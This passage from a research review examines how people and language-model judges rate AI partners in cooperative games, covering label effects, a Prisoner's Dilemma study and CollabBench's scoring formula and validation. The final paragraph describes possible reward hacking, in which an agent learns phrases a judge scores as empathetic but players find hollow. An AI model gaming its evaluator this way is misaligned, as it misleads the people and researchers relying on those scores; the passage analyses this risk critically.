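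Labels mattered more when people had to choose between individuals. In the bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, participants left players labelled "AI" out of deals more often, although every player was human. Hanabi is similar in one respect, because participants rate a single partner whose every move they have seen. The null result for group ratings is therefore weak evidence that labels had no effect on the Hanabi ratings.

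*Playing Against the Machine* is sometimes relevant to the same question, but it varies the actual partner as well as the label. Its 234 participants knew whether they were playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-5.2 or with another person. Without chat, they cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. This rose to 84% with one conversation before each game and to 85% with a conversation before every round.

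When there was a conversation before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with a person. The difference was of borderline significance and was no longer distinguishable from zero in the last three games. It may have had nothing to do with the AI label. The AI nearly always opened by cooperating, participants had 120 seconds to chat with it but only 40 with a person, and the two groups played at different universities. The experiment shows that people will cooperate readily with a partner they know to be an AI, but it can't show how they would have treated the same partner if it had been labeled differently.

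### A language model as the rater

Researchers can have a language model rate thousands of games without tiring participants or compensating them with course credit. *CollabBench*, published in June 2026, uses one to rate partners on helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy in Overcooked and in a household game where two players collect objects.

The judge reads the record in windows of three of the partner's decisions. For each quality, a window starts with 5 points and loses 1 to 3 for every fault, such as ignoring a request. The score for the whole game is

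S = 5 − 0.8 (V / n) − 0.8 G − P

V is the number of faults, n is the number of windows, G is the number of points lost in the worst window, and P is a penalty of up to 2 points if fewer than 15% of the partner's decisions are to send a message. If a partner commits five faults in ten windows, loses 2 points in the worst one and sends enough messages to avoid the penalty, its score is 5 − 0.4 − 1.6 = 3, so the worst window lowers the score four times as much as the overall number of faults.

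The formula therefore reflects opinions about what players want. For example, a quiet partner loses points even if the player wanted silence, as some players in other studies did.

The researchers checked the judge by comparing its scores with human ratings of household games. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two raters rank the same games.

| Judge | Helpfulness | Trustfulness | Empathy |
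|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The larger Qwen model agreed with people more closely than the smaller one did, especially on helpfulness. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3.1 for their main results. Correlations of about 0.75 are encouraging, but the paper doesn't report how many people supplied the ratings. The games covered five types of player and five tasks. If that means 25 games, the 95% interval around 0.75 runs from about 0.5 to 0.9, and the differences between the two strongest judges could be due to chance.

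The paper also doesn't report how well the human raters agreed with one another. If two people's ratings typically correlate at 0.8, the judge is nearly as good as another person, but if they correlate at only 0.5, the judge may be matching an average that hides a lot of disagreement. Because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, a judge that rated every partner 2 points too low could still have a correlation of 1.

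The correlation also doesn't show that the judge agrees with players. A language model simulated the players in these games, so the human raters were judging how well a partner had treated a program. Someone reading a record of a game may also not mind things that would annoy a player.

In a separate study, 15 real players, 12 of them men, worked with three versions of a small Qwen model and answered five questions after each: two on helpfulness, two on trustfulness and one on empathy. The empathy question was "Did Bob seem supportive and collaborative?" (Bob was the partner's name). Because there was only one empathy question, the researchers could not check whether answers to different empathy questions agreed. The first helpfulness question combined three questions: whether Bob's actions fitted the shared goals, whether Bob seemed to understand the plan and whether its actions made sense.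 A player who would answer yes to one and no to another could not give a good answer to the combined question.

One version of the model had no extra training, the second was trained only to finish tasks efficiently, and the third was also trained to send messages and to earn high marks from a language-model judge. People finished in fewer steps with either the second or third version than with the first, but they rated the third highest on all three qualities and described the second as efficient but cold. In games with simulated players, the second version had almost stopped sending messages.

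This is better evidence for the judge than the correlations are, because training a partner to score higher with the judge also made people like the partner more. But the third version was also given a separate reward for sending messages. The study didn't include a version trained with that reward alone, so people may have preferred the third version simply because it talked to them.

Goodhart's law applies to a judge's scores too, once they become a training target. An agent may learn phrases that a language model rates as empathetic but that players find hollow after many repetitions, and a correlation measured on earlier agents would not reveal this. The researchers acknowledge that such reward hacking remains a problem and that human ratings are still essential for checking the judge. Those ratings would have to come from people who have played with the newly trained agent, so the researchers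 would have to collect them again after each round of training.
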